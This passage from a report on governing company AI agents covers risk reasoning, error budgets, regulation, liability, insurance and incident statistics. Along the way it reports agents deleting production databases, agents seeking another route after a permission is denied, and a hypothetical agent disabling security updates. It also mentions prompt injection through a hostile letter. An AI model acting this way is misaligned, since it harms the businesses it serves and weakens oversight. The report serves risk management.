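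*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) stresses that this process can happen without anyone intending harm. Pressure to produce gradually shifts the burden of proof onto whoever argues for caution, and with a new technology that person has no operating experience to cite. Rehberger applies this idea to agents, arguing that teams take "temporary" shortcuts, the systems keep working, and the shortcuts become the new baseline. Companies then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison (2025), who recommended the essay in a post of the same name, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm that made headlines.

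A few years without an incident are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a team drops a control and thinks the yearly chance of a major loss is equally likely to be 1% or 4%. Five years without an incident would have a 95.1% chance at the lower rate and an 81.5% chance at the higher one, so after such a period the team's probability that the true rate is 4% should fall only from 50% to about 46%. Most people would feel far more reassured. Many managers will also have moved on by then. Even at the 4% rate, a manager who stays for two years has a 92% chance of never seeing a major loss.

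Agents build up a record faster than space shuttles did. NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions before Challenger was lost, while the retailer's support agents handle 24 refund requests in under three minutes. A month without incidents is therefore good evidence about common errors, but it provides very little evidence about an attacker who has not tried yet or a permission the agent has never used.

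Vaughan's concept is also much easier to apply after an accident than before one. Organisations relax many rules without harm, and researchers rarely study those cases. Some rules should be dropped. Singapore's GovTech, for example, dropped several controls on coding agents because they were too cumbersome. Whenever a team relaxes a rule, it can guard against drift by recording what evidence supports the change and what would reverse it. Temporary exceptions should expire automatically, so that anyone who wants to keep one has to argue for it again.

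### Remedies already in use

An error budget gives teams a measure of reliability to weigh against launch dates. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has overspent its budget for the preceding four weeks halts all changes and releases. Real Python's *error budget* calls this a widely copied policy, with exceptions for the most urgent issues and security fixes. The halt gives the team permission to work only on reliability for a while, and Google's policy states that it isn't a punishment.

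Google Cloud describes the escalation policy of one Google reliability team. Software alerts the reliability engineers when the reliability target is at risk, and if they cannot protect it alone, they call in the developers. If the 30-day error budget runs out and nobody has found the root cause, the reliability engineers block releases. *Engineering Error Budgets* describes how GitLab uses the same method, with an added incentive because its contracts with customers include availability.

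These documents show that companies use error budgets, but they don't measure how much harm the budgets prevent. For agents, the method suits errors that are frequent and small. The retailer might accept wrong decisions on 0.1% of refund requests. At 600 requests an hour and ten hours a day, its agents handle 168,000 requests in four weeks, so the budget is 168 errors. When the agents exceed it, the support team stops adding features until errors are back within the budget. The team can still narrow the agents' permissions, because that counts as a security fix.

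The budget is no use against the $5 million loss, because the first such event would exceed any budget the company could sensibly set. The retailer can instead count near misses, such as refunds the payment service rejected, attempts to use a permission the agent doesn't have, and tokens found to grant more access than the register states. The count should come from systems the agent team doesn't run, or the team will have a reason to report fewer near misses.

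When a ready-made platform automatically gives every new agent its own identity, logs and a narrowly scoped access token, the secure way to launch is also the quickest. Amazon says it applies policies to its agents in layers: fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for the agent, and a narrower policy generated for each task. Brandwine has also found that an agent told only that it lacks a permission tends to try another way to reach the same goal. Telling it why the action is forbidden, for example because it would disrupt production, brought "dramatically better results", though Brandwine gave no figures. A shared platform can include such explanations in its error messages, so each team doesn't have to write its own. Brandwine concedes that none of these layers is foolproof.

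Launch reviews have a mixed record. After Challenger, NASA let engineers take part in every level of its Flight Readiness Review and had astronauts sign the final approval. It still lost Columbia to a problem it had discussed for years. A review is most useful when the reviewers bring evidence that the team doesn't control.

Pay can influence the people who set launch dates. After a US government board criticised Microsoft over an intrusion from China, the company accepted all 16 of the recommendations that applied to it and changed its bonuses. From July 2024, cybersecurity determined one third of each senior leader's individual performance evaluation and became part of ordinary employees' reviews (HR Brew, 2024). That autumn, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash incentive, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of $10.66 million (Fortune, 2024).

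The bonus rule covers cybersecurity in general and affects only part of a bonus, so it probably has little effect on decisions about a single agent. The company also sets the security milestones, and executives may choose ones they expect to meet. Nadella's reduction was voluntary and came after the damage. Even so, both involve real money, unlike most statements about a culture of safety. For lower-level managers, promotion may matter more than a bonus. A company that promotes people for launching agents could wait a year and review how each agent has behaved, including after the manager has moved to another team.

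### The case against central control

Every week that a useful agent waits for approval costs the company money. The $50,000 control brings a net gain of $100,000 in its first year. If the agent is worth $25,000 a week, a four-week delay for review cancels that gain, and a longer delay leaves the company worse off than if it had skipped the control. Brandwine describes this as a choice between the risk of untested software and the risk of falling behind.

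Central rules also become outdated quickly. In the memo, Terkowitz declines to define good engineering practice with AI because any definition "will likely look antiquated by this time next year", and warns that written standards can keep practice from changing while the rest of the world moves on. The same applies to safety standards. Many companies thought it made sense in 2025 to require a person to approve every command, but Anthropic has since found in tests that a classifier catches far more dangerous commands than tired users do.

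Staff who find the official tools too limited may use others. Amazon restricted its developers' use of Anthropic's Claude Code, which frustrated them, partly because they were promoting the product to customers but couldn't use it at work. Amazon later widened the choice of tools, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. Secret use is harder to document than this kind of frustration because it leaves little trace in the company's systems. If an employee pastes customer records into an agent on a personal account, the company's logs, caps and approval steps don't cover what happens to them there, and the security team cannot revoke a token it doesn't know about.

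The model can show how much evasion a rule can survive. Suppose an unsanctioned agent has an 8% yearly chance of the $5 million loss, twice that of an official agent without the control. It costs the company $400,000 a year in expectation, against $200,000 for an official agent without the control and $100,000 for one with it, including the price of the control. If a fraction u of teams evade the rule, the average cost per agent is

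(1 − u) × $100,000 + u × $400,000.

This exceeds $200,000 once u is more than one third, so a rule that two thirds of teams follow may be no better than no rule. The 8% is invented, but the calculation shows why a security team should care whether its process is pleasant to use.

Control can also turn into paperwork. Vaughan found that NASA's staff followed its rules closely and became overconfident, because they believed that following every procedure meant they had done everything possible for safety. A company can likewise fill in a risk form for each agent and never check whether the agent's access tokens match the form. The people who know most about an agent then spend their time describing it, and reviewers learn to check the forms for blank fields.

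These objections are strongest against controls that need a person's time. They are much weaker against a cap in the payment service or a token that works only in staging. Once the platform provides these controls, teams don't have to wait in a queue for them and can't satisfy them by filling in a form. A company can address much of this criticism by automating the common controls, keeping human review for the few agents that could cause a very large loss, and publishing how long its reviews take. If the reviewers miss a deadline, the agent can start with read-only access. Some delay will remain, but it is usually worth accepting for an agent that can move money or delete customer data.

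### When an agent can stay a feature

For some agents, the product's own safeguards are enough. In the model, the control costs $50,000 and reduces the yearly chance of a loss by three percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the loss would be more than about $1.67 million. For an agent that could do at most $20,000 of damage, the control would save the company at most $600 a year on average, so buying it would be a mistake even if the team bore the whole loss.

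A team can reasonably treat an agent as a feature when someone else's access rules already limit the damage it can do. For example, a marketing team's agent might draft product descriptions from public information. An editor checks and publishes the text, and anyone can restore an earlier draft, so if the agent writes nonsense, the team wastes an afternoon. A good prompt and the product's default settings are enough. The same is true of a prototype that runs on invented data in staging, provided its token doesn't work in production.

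A team that treats an agent as a feature should be able to show that the worst plausible loss is small, falls mostly on the team itself, and can be undone. A low chance of failure is a weaker reason, because the team is likely to underestimate that chance after a few quiet months. Small agents can also fail together. If 500 of them connect through one vendor and a thief steals that vendor's tokens, as happened with Drift, the company has one large incident. Even agents that look harmless therefore belong in the register, with an entry that takes a minute to complete.

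The judgement needs repeating when the agent's access changes. Once the marketing agent can publish directly to the shop's website, it can advertise a $900 television for $90, and the sales department bears the loss.

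## What regulators, courts and insurers require of the deploying company

A company whose agent can hurt only its own business may decide for itself how strictly to control it. Once customers, personal data or a bank are involved, outsiders also set requirements. These differ most in what happens to a company that ignores them. Breaking a law can bring a fine. A financial supervisor can count weak practice against a bank without fining it. Voluntary guidance carries no penalty. A partner can sue over a breached contract, and an insurer can refuse to pay a claim.

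| Demand | Permissions | Changes | Oversight | Incidents | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Security that fits the risk | Fresh assessment when the risk changes | A person, on request, for significant automated decisions | Report within 72 hours | Data protection authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Use within the provider's instructions | Large changes can bring a provider's duties | A trained person with authority | Stop use, inform provider and authorities | Market surveillance authorities |
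| Singapore's financial supervisor | Each firm's own risk assessment | Controls over the AI's life cycle | Board and senior management | A separate, binding notice | The supervisor |
| Six cyber agencies' guide | Least privilege | Phased release, rollback | Approval of high-impact actions | A tested response plan | Nobody |
| Singapore's agent framework | Limits on tools and data | Reviews graded by risk | Audited checkpoints | Alerts with agreed responses | Nobody |
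| Vendor contract | Customer protects its credentials | Vendor can usually alter the service | Customer checks the output | Notice, as negotiated | The other party, often only in a dispute |
| Insurance policy | Answers on the application form | Insurer may need to know | Sometimes an audit | Prompt notice | Insurer, at application and claim |

### European law

Much of the law that applies to AI agents predates them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach to include accidental loss and destruction as well as theft. If the GDPR had covered the bookings that PocketOS lost, their deletion would have counted as a breach even though no outsider was involved. PocketOS would have had to tell its rental firms without undue delay. Each firm would then have had 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, unless the loss was unlikely to put anyone's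 rights at risk. Regulators have begun to explain how these rules apply to agents. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* lists the French, British and Spanish authorities among those that have published on the subject.

The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for deployers of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 26, a deployer must:

- use the system as the provider's instructions describe
- give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
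- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative enough
- monitor the system, and stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities if it presents a serious risk
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them
- inform workers before using the system on them, and inform people when it helps make decisions about them.

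The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the cap is the lower of the two. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the 2026 amendments delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent's classification depends on the job it does. Annex III covers recruitment and the management of workers, credit scoring, access to public benefits, education, policing and the safety of critical infrastructure, among other areas. It covers an agent that ranks the retailer's job applicants, but not the retailer's refund agent. An agent that only books interviews might be exempt because the task is narrow and procedural, but the exemption doesn't apply if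 the system profiles people.

Sorting systems this way protects people from unfair decisions, but the category doesn't depend on how much an agent could destroy with its access token. The coding agents at PocketOS, Replit and Amazon could delete a company's data, yet they would normally fall outside Article 26.

A deployer can also take on heavier duties without noticing. If the retailer's personnel team asks a general office agent to rank CVs, it has changed the agent's intended purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25, the retailer then counts as the provider and has to document the system, test it and assess its conformity before use. A register of each agent's purpose helps only if somebody updates it when the purpose changes.

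### Singapore's financial supervisor

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* notes that this includes agents. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that the guidelines expect institutions to set clear accountability for oversight, manage risks across the AI's life cycle, manage risks from third-party AI, and match their effort to the risk.

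The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) treats its guidelines as statements of good practice. A firm that departs from them commits no offence and pays no civil penalty, but MAS can take the departure into account when it assesses how risky the firm is. Banks care about that assessment, so they have a reason to follow the guidelines.

Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reports that firms should meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, the earlier sections cover oversight and risk management systems, and the later ones cover life cycle controls and capability. A bank may therefore have its committees and policies in place a year before MAS expects controls on each system. That order makes some sense, because a bank has to find and rank its AI systems before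 it can decide which controls each one needs, but it also means that an access token with overly broad permissions could stay in use for another year.

CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are responsible for the AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties develop or run. An older, binding MAS notice on technology risk sets a stricter rule for incidents. It gives a firm one hour after discovering a severe incident to notify MAS, and 14 days to submit an analysis of the root cause. These deadlines apply whether the cause was an AI agent or a failed disk.

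MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for agents, Tan reports. In July 2026 it published a white paper with banks and fintech companies, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed action before it runs, to keep the agent within its mandate and risk limits. These checkpoints are similar to the gateway that Kaptein and colleagues propose, and firms have tested them in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews.

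The next step concerns agents that customers bring to the bank. Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, reports a speech of 19 November in which MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers against sharing their logins with agents. The bank can't distinguish an agent using a customer's login from the customer, or tell whether the agent is following instructions. If it exceeds them, Chia asked, "who bears responsibility?" MAS has not yet settled this. It will develop a "know your agent" protocol that gives a bank the agent's identity, the person or company it represents, its authority and mandate, and information about its origins and reliability. The bank can then decide what the agent may do and give it a dedicated channel.

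MAS is also setting up a trial in which a company's agent may decide when to move the company's money between accounts. The company sets the agent's mandate, and the bank sets the controls and the terms on which it accepts each instruction. Because the bank sets these limits, the company cannot loosen them to meet a sales target.

### The six cyber agencies' guide

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. It has no legal force, and its disclaimer warns readers not to treat it as legal advice. The agencies divide the risks into five groups:

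- privilege risks, where an agent has more access than it needs or a thief takes over its identity
- design and configuration risks, such as an unvetted component or a permission check that runs only at startup
- behaviour risks, where an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts
- structural risks, where agents keep handing a vague task to one another until the system runs short of resources, and some accept others' invented results as true
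- accountability risks, where a chain of agents approves a wrong payment and nobody can tell which step caused it.

The groups overlap, as the agencies' examples show. The groups are mainly useful as a checklist, because a company that thinks only about prompt injection will miss a stale permission check.

The agencies advise companies to treat agents as part of their ordinary cyber security. An agent runs on software and networks, so the company can use the identity system, monitoring and incident procedures it already has. This saves money and gives the work to people who know how to revoke a credential. An appendix lists what a company should have in place before deploying any agent, including credentials that expire when the job is complete. If PocketOS's token for domain changes had been made that way, it would have stopped working long before the agent found it. But existing procedures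 need adapting, and the agencies concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", because they think gaps in current evaluations make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since a company may be able to simplify the task or drop it.

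Many companies have gone well beyond what this advice allows. AWS engineers let an agent change a system that customers use, and PocketOS ran an agent where it could find a key to the company's live database. Even the retailer's support agent reads names, addresses and orders and pays out money, so on a strict reading it fails both halves of the test. Other deployers, such as Dayos and many of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed, are closer to the advice.

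The guide is less strict in its details. The agencies recommend both human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, and special credentials for privileged ones. Companies would need neither safeguard if they used agents only for harmless work. The agencies also do not define "low-risk". A refund agent with a $200 cap, an hourly limit and no access to other customers' orders might qualify if the company judges the risk after adding controls, but almost no agent that can write to a customer database qualifies if the company judges the task alone. The first reading is more useful because it gives companies a reason to add controls, whereas few will follow a ban on most of what they bought agents to do. The strict reading is easier to defend for power stations and defence systems, which the agencies had in mind.

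### Singapore's framework and the chain of suppliers

IMDA's framework is voluntary too. Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) presented it at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance for organisations that build their own agents or buy them. It has four parts: limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls throughout the agent's life, and helping users act responsibly. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May and updated it on 5 June. It calls the framework a living document and is still asking companies for feedback and case studies.

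The fourth part has no close equivalent in the other documents. Users should know what an agent can do, what data it can reach and what they themselves are responsible for. IMDA also wants staff to keep their skills, and version 1.5 explains how losing them can threaten a business. If the retailer's clerks have not judged a refund claim in two years, they will be little help with refunds when an engineer has to switch the agents off.

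Accountability is harder to assign when several companies build and run one agent. Version 1.5 separates the platform provider from the system provider (the app developer that builds the agent system), so the chain now includes the model's maker, the platform provider, the system provider and the deployer. This is useful because each can correct different faults. Suppose a hostile letter causes the retailer's bought-in agent to refund a stranger. The model's maker can train the model to resist such text. The platform provider can offer a separate identity for each agent, and the system provider can choose the tools and write the prompt. Only the retailer can decide how much the agent may pay out, and it usually has the only contract with a customer who complains.

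A company can hold more than one of these roles. If the retailer builds the agent itself, it is both system provider and deployer, so it alone is responsible for a bad prompt. If it buys the agent, it should settle before signing which supplier fixes which fault, and how quickly. The framework cannot force a supplier to agree, but a customer's lawyer could cite the framework in a lawsuit as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

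### NIST's work on agent identity

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 26, and NIST's work on agents is at an early stage. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, and in February it announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research. The same month NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation and accepted comments until 2 April. The centre proposed a demonstration project using existing standards such as OAuth, and asked how a company should identify an agent, prove on whose behalf it acts and record what it does.

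None of these documents requires anything of a deployer. NIST's publications often become binding later, when contracts require companies to follow them. American defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information, for example, must follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171. Until NIST finishes a comparable publication for agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer companies to NIST's existing guidance on zero trust, under which a system checks every request wherever it comes from.

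### When an agent makes a promise or a purchase

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died, and the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

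Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. A retailer that links to its refund policy under its agent's answers should not expect the link to protect it if an answer is wrong.

The case has limits as a precedent. The tribunal hears small claims, its rulings do not bind other courts, and it awarded only about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot gave wrong information but took no action. The tribunal's reasoning was ordinary, however, and a company responsible for its chatbot's statements would probably also be responsible for its agent's actions.

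Contract law in the United States already covers some of those acts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If the retailer's purchasing agent orders 10,000 televisions instead of 100, the retailer can't get out of the contract simply by showing that nobody approved the order. The act also lets individuals, but not companies like the retailer, undo an error they made while dealing with a company's electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to correct it and they meet certain other conditions.

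Later cases test how far responsibility extends along the chain. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California decided in 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which makes a screening tool, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling did not release the employers or decide whether Workday had discriminated. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an agent that shopped on Amazon's site through customers' accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed in arguing that a customer's permission did not give the agent Amazon's permission, and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of those accounts. An appeals court soon suspended the order. The dispute suggests that a deployer's agent may not be allowed on a site even if it has a valid login.

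### What vendors agree to pay

Standard terms for business software make it difficult for a deployer that pays for its agent's mistake to recover the money from the vendor. These terms commonly disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, exclude lost profits, and cap the vendor's total liability at the past twelve months' fees. Vendors often promise to defend customers against copyright claims, but that promise doesn't cover losses such as a deleted database.

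Suppose the retailer pays $20,000 a month for its agent and a fault in the product causes a $5 million loss. The vendor would owe at most $240,000, or 4.8% of the loss, even if it were entirely to blame.

The EU's new product liability directive limits such clauses, but only to protect individuals. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who is injured or loses private data because of defective software can claim compensation from its maker without proving fault, and a contract cannot exclude this right. The directive does not cover business losses or data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped a company in PocketOS's position.

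Large customers can negotiate better terms. Judging by the incidents, useful clauses include a higher liability cap for security failures, advance notice of model changes, access to the vendor's logs and a deadline for reporting stolen tokens. With a 24-hour deadline, Cloudflare would have learned of the Drift theft two days sooner. A small company usually can't change the terms, but it can choose a vendor that offers narrow permission scopes.

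Some contracts require enforced controls. A retailer that accepts payment cards agrees to follow the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. For systems that handle card data, the standard requires retailers to limit both people and software accounts to the access they need, and to keep audit logs for twelve months. Outside assessors examine the larger retailers, and a retailer that fails can face fees or be barred from taking cards. An agent with access to those systems comes under the same rules, although the standard wasn't written with agents in mind.

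### Insurance

A company's existing insurance may not cover an agent's mistake. Cyber policies commonly pay for break-ins, and some also pay for accidental system failures. If an authorised agent deletes data using a valid token, nobody has broken in, so coverage can depend on how the policy defines a system failure. Professional liability insurance may cover harm the agent does to a client, but not harm to the company itself.

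Some insurers are explicitly excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. Others sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla offers policies for AI failures through the Lloyd's market. The startup AIUC combines insurance for agents with an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1.

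Insurers could reward good controls with lower premiums, but without such a discount, insurance weakens a company's reason to install them. For example, the $50,000 control that cuts the yearly chance of a $5 million loss from 4% to 1% saves an uninsured company $150,000 a year on average. If the company has a policy under which it pays only the first $500,000 of a loss, the control saves it 3% of $500,000, or $15,000, which is less than the control costs. The insurer gains the other $135,000. A premium discount of more than $35,000 would make the control worthwhile for the company again.

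To offer that discount, the insurer has to know how much the control reduces losses and whether the customer really has it. Few agents have caused insured losses, so insurers have little data for setting prices. They can ask on the application form whether the company limits its agents' permissions, but a manager may answer yes in good faith without knowing about a token like PocketOS's. If the answer is false, the company can lose its cover when it makes a claim. Audits give better evidence, but they cost money and don't account for later changes to the agent.

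### Enforced controls or documents

The rules with the most legal force tend to be the least specific about controls. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a competent overseer, instructions, notices and logs. A company could satisfy much of that with a job description, a training certificate and an archive, while the agent keeps an access token that lets it delete everything. The Act's human oversight requirement is the most likely to fall short, because approvers miss so many bad requests. The specific advice on tokens and gateways is in documents that nobody enforces. Version 1.5 of IMDA's guidance, for example, adds an overview that distinguishes structural and rule-based controls from those in the prompt.

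Lawmakers have good reasons to keep requirements general. A law that prescribed today's token format would soon be out of date, and a control that suits a bank may be wasteful for a florist. The records are also useful. Logs kept for the six-month minimum in Article 26, for example, would have reached back to the start of the Drift intrusion.

General duties also have more force after an accident. A data protection authority investigating a deleted database can ask whether the company's security was appropriate to the risk, and a policy document is weak evidence that it was if the agent's token could delete every customer's records. Liability also takes effect only after the damage is done, and a well-written risk form does not reduce the damages the company owes.

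On balance, today's AI-specific rules push companies to produce documents first. Counterparties that can refuse a transaction push harder for enforced controls. These include card networks and, if MAS's plans succeed, banks that turn away an agent without a mandate. Supervisors could add to this pressure with little effort by asking companies to demonstrate their controls as well as provide the policy. At the retailer, for example, an examiner could have someone submit a $201 refund with the agent's token and see whether the payment service rejects it.

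## How often deployed agents cause harm, and how good the counts are

Insurers need to know how often agents cause losses, and so do companies deciding whether a control is worth its cost, but nobody has published a reliable figure. Researchers have collected incidents that became public, and vendors have paid for surveys that ask companies what went wrong. These sources show how agents do damage and suggest that many companies have had some trouble, but they do not give the probability that a particular agent will cause a loss in a given year.

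### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected cases for the data security company Cyera in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. They began with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online threads about production failures. They prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out harm done by agents and sort it into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including the 188 in the headline figure.

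Halamish and Tokarev define the 188 cases in two ways. In one passage, they include cases where an autonomous system directly harmed an organisation and no outside attacker was involved, and in another, cases that affected a company's production environment. An agent that wipes an employee's laptop meets the first definition but not the second.

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
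| Weak access control, bypassed guardrails or escalated privileges | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical operations | 30 |
| Silent errors, such as fabricated records | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial loss | 19 |

The categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may appear twice. Deletion is the most common kind of damage, and most of those cases involve coding agents that ran without a confirmation step. Halamish and Tokarev attribute most failures to agents that put finishing the task ahead of the organisation's security, but they publish no count of causes. The second-largest category, weak access control, is a cause, while the others are kinds of damage. A case like PocketOS could therefore fit under both weak access control and a kind of damage.

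The collection also includes events that have little to do with an agent's decisions. In one, a publicly accessible database exposed the records of an AI support system at Sears Home Services. Three cases each involve a bill of exactly $47,000 from an agent stuck in a loop, so the collection may include the same story more than once. The account of PocketOS describes some data as permanently lost, although Railway had recovered it a month earlier.

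Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series of posts promoting the launch of Agent Guardian, a product Cyera sells to address this problem. The collection is useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong, but its totals are too uncertain to support precise percentages.

### What the public databases record

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, which go into a review queue. It groups news reports about the same event under one numbered incident, so heavy coverage does not inflate the count. The database preserves what the press wrote, so researchers still have to check it. For example, the PocketOS deletion is Incident 1469, with three reports. One of them, a news article stored as *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), gives the wrong date for the deletion and repeats as fact Jer Crane's disputed claim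 that Railway's tokens had no narrower scopes.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more on automation. Software summarises the news coverage and labels the event an "incident" if AI has led to harm or a "hazard" if it only might. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* classifies the harm as economic and reputational. It lists real estate among the industries, although PocketOS serves car-rental firms. The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views.

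An entry may not describe a specific event. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) is labelled an "incident" but appears to summarise a general article about agents and hacking. Cyera drew on both databases, so the same case may appear in all three sources even if no one has independently confirmed it.

### What the surveys asked, and who paid

Surveys can reach companies that never publicise an incident. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, published two surveys for different sponsors within five days in April 2026. Other widely quoted figures come from Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025), Ivanti's *Scaling AI in IT Operations* (2026) and Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026).

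| Survey | Respondents | Result | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | 418 IT and security staff, January 2026 | 65% had an "AI agent-related" incident in the past year | Identity and access controls for agents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | 445 IT and security staff | 47% had a "security incident involving an AI agent" in the past year | Security and governance for agents |
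| Kiteworks | 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders, late 2025 | 60% had no AI "kill switch" in place | Data governance software |
| Ivanti | 1,500 IT professionals, February and March 2026 | 85% said every agent and workflow had a named owner; 42% said accountability was clear | IT management software |
| Teleport | 205 infrastructure security leaders, December 2025 | 59% had, or suspected, an AI-related incident | Access control for infrastructure |

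Every sponsor in the table sells something meant to reduce these harms. Even if the answers are true, a sponsor can influence which questions people answer and which results become headlines. Token Security, for example, helped write the questionnaire for the survey it paid for.

The 65% figure has also been misattributed. Ellison (2026), in *Enterprises Are Running AI Agents in Production. Most Can’t Control Them*, credits it to the Kiteworks forecast, which contains no such figure.

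The gap between 65% and 47% is too large to be chance. With samples of 418 and, according to Claw Times (2026), 445, random error would normally move each result by at most about five percentage points. The wording is a more likely explanation, because an "agent-related" incident could be almost anything, while a "security incident" sounds more serious. The surveys may also have reached different kinds of companies.

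Kiteworks interprets its 60% as the share of organisations that cannot quickly stop a misbehaving agent. But it surveyed companies that had agents on their roadmaps, and only a third had or planned autonomous workflow agents. The 60% may therefore include companies that have no kill switch because they have no agents yet, and others that can revoke an agent's token but don't call this a kill switch.

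Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), a follow-up survey of 459 people in spring 2026, gives inconsistent figures for the share of organisations with a kill switch, 30% in one place and 21% in another. Among organisations that had deployed AI, 64% reported an AI-specific incident. The most common types were employees pasting confidential data into AI tools and using AI without approval, neither of which requires an agent to take any action.

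Ivanti's two figures imply that at least 43% of its respondents reported named owners without clear accountability. Microsoft's paired roles carry the same risk. The question covered every agent and workflow in the respondent's IT department, so the answers are weak evidence about agents run by a sales or finance team. Ivanti did not weight the sample and warns that people may be biased when they judge their own organisations.

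Respondents may not know the answers, either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which the security vendor Aembit paid for, reports that 68% could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. In the follow-up survey by Kiteworks, 49% could not name their company's log platform without asking a colleague. Such companies could easily miss an agent's mistake or blame an agent for an employee's mistake.

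### The missing denominator

Nobody knows the number of deployments or what share of incidents becomes public, so the rate of harm is unknown. If 188 incidents came from 10,000 deployments, nearly 2% of deployments went badly wrong, but if they came from ten million, about one in 53,000 did.

Let C be the number of public cases, N the number of deployments, and r the share of incidents that becomes public. The number of incidents per deployment is then

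C ÷ (r × N).

With C = 188, the possible answers are far apart.

| Deployments | Incidents per 1,000 deployments if all become public | If 1% become public |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18.8 | 1,880 |
| 1 million | 0.19 | 18.8 |
| 10 million | 0.019 | 1.9 |

Even the word "deployment" needs a definition. The retailer's sixty copies of its refund agent, which handle 600 requests an hour, could count as one deployment or sixty. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 58% of organisations estimated that they had between one and 100 agents, and the alliance saw signs of confusion about what counts as an autonomous agent.

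Incident counts can rise while the rate per agent falls, so a count alone can't show whether the rate is rising unless we also know how many agents are in use. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, about 2.5 a month, and a sharp increase from December. If the count rose tenfold, to 25 a month, while the number of agents in use grew twentyfold, each agent would be half as likely as before to cause a public incident.

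The denominator in a survey is the number of companies asked, so a company with one agent counts as much as a company with 5,000. If every agent independently has a 1% chance of an incident in a year, a company with ten agents has about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and a company with 100 has about a 63% chance. A survey in which 65% of companies report an incident could therefore reflect companies that run many agents, each of which rarely fails.

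### Which incidents become public

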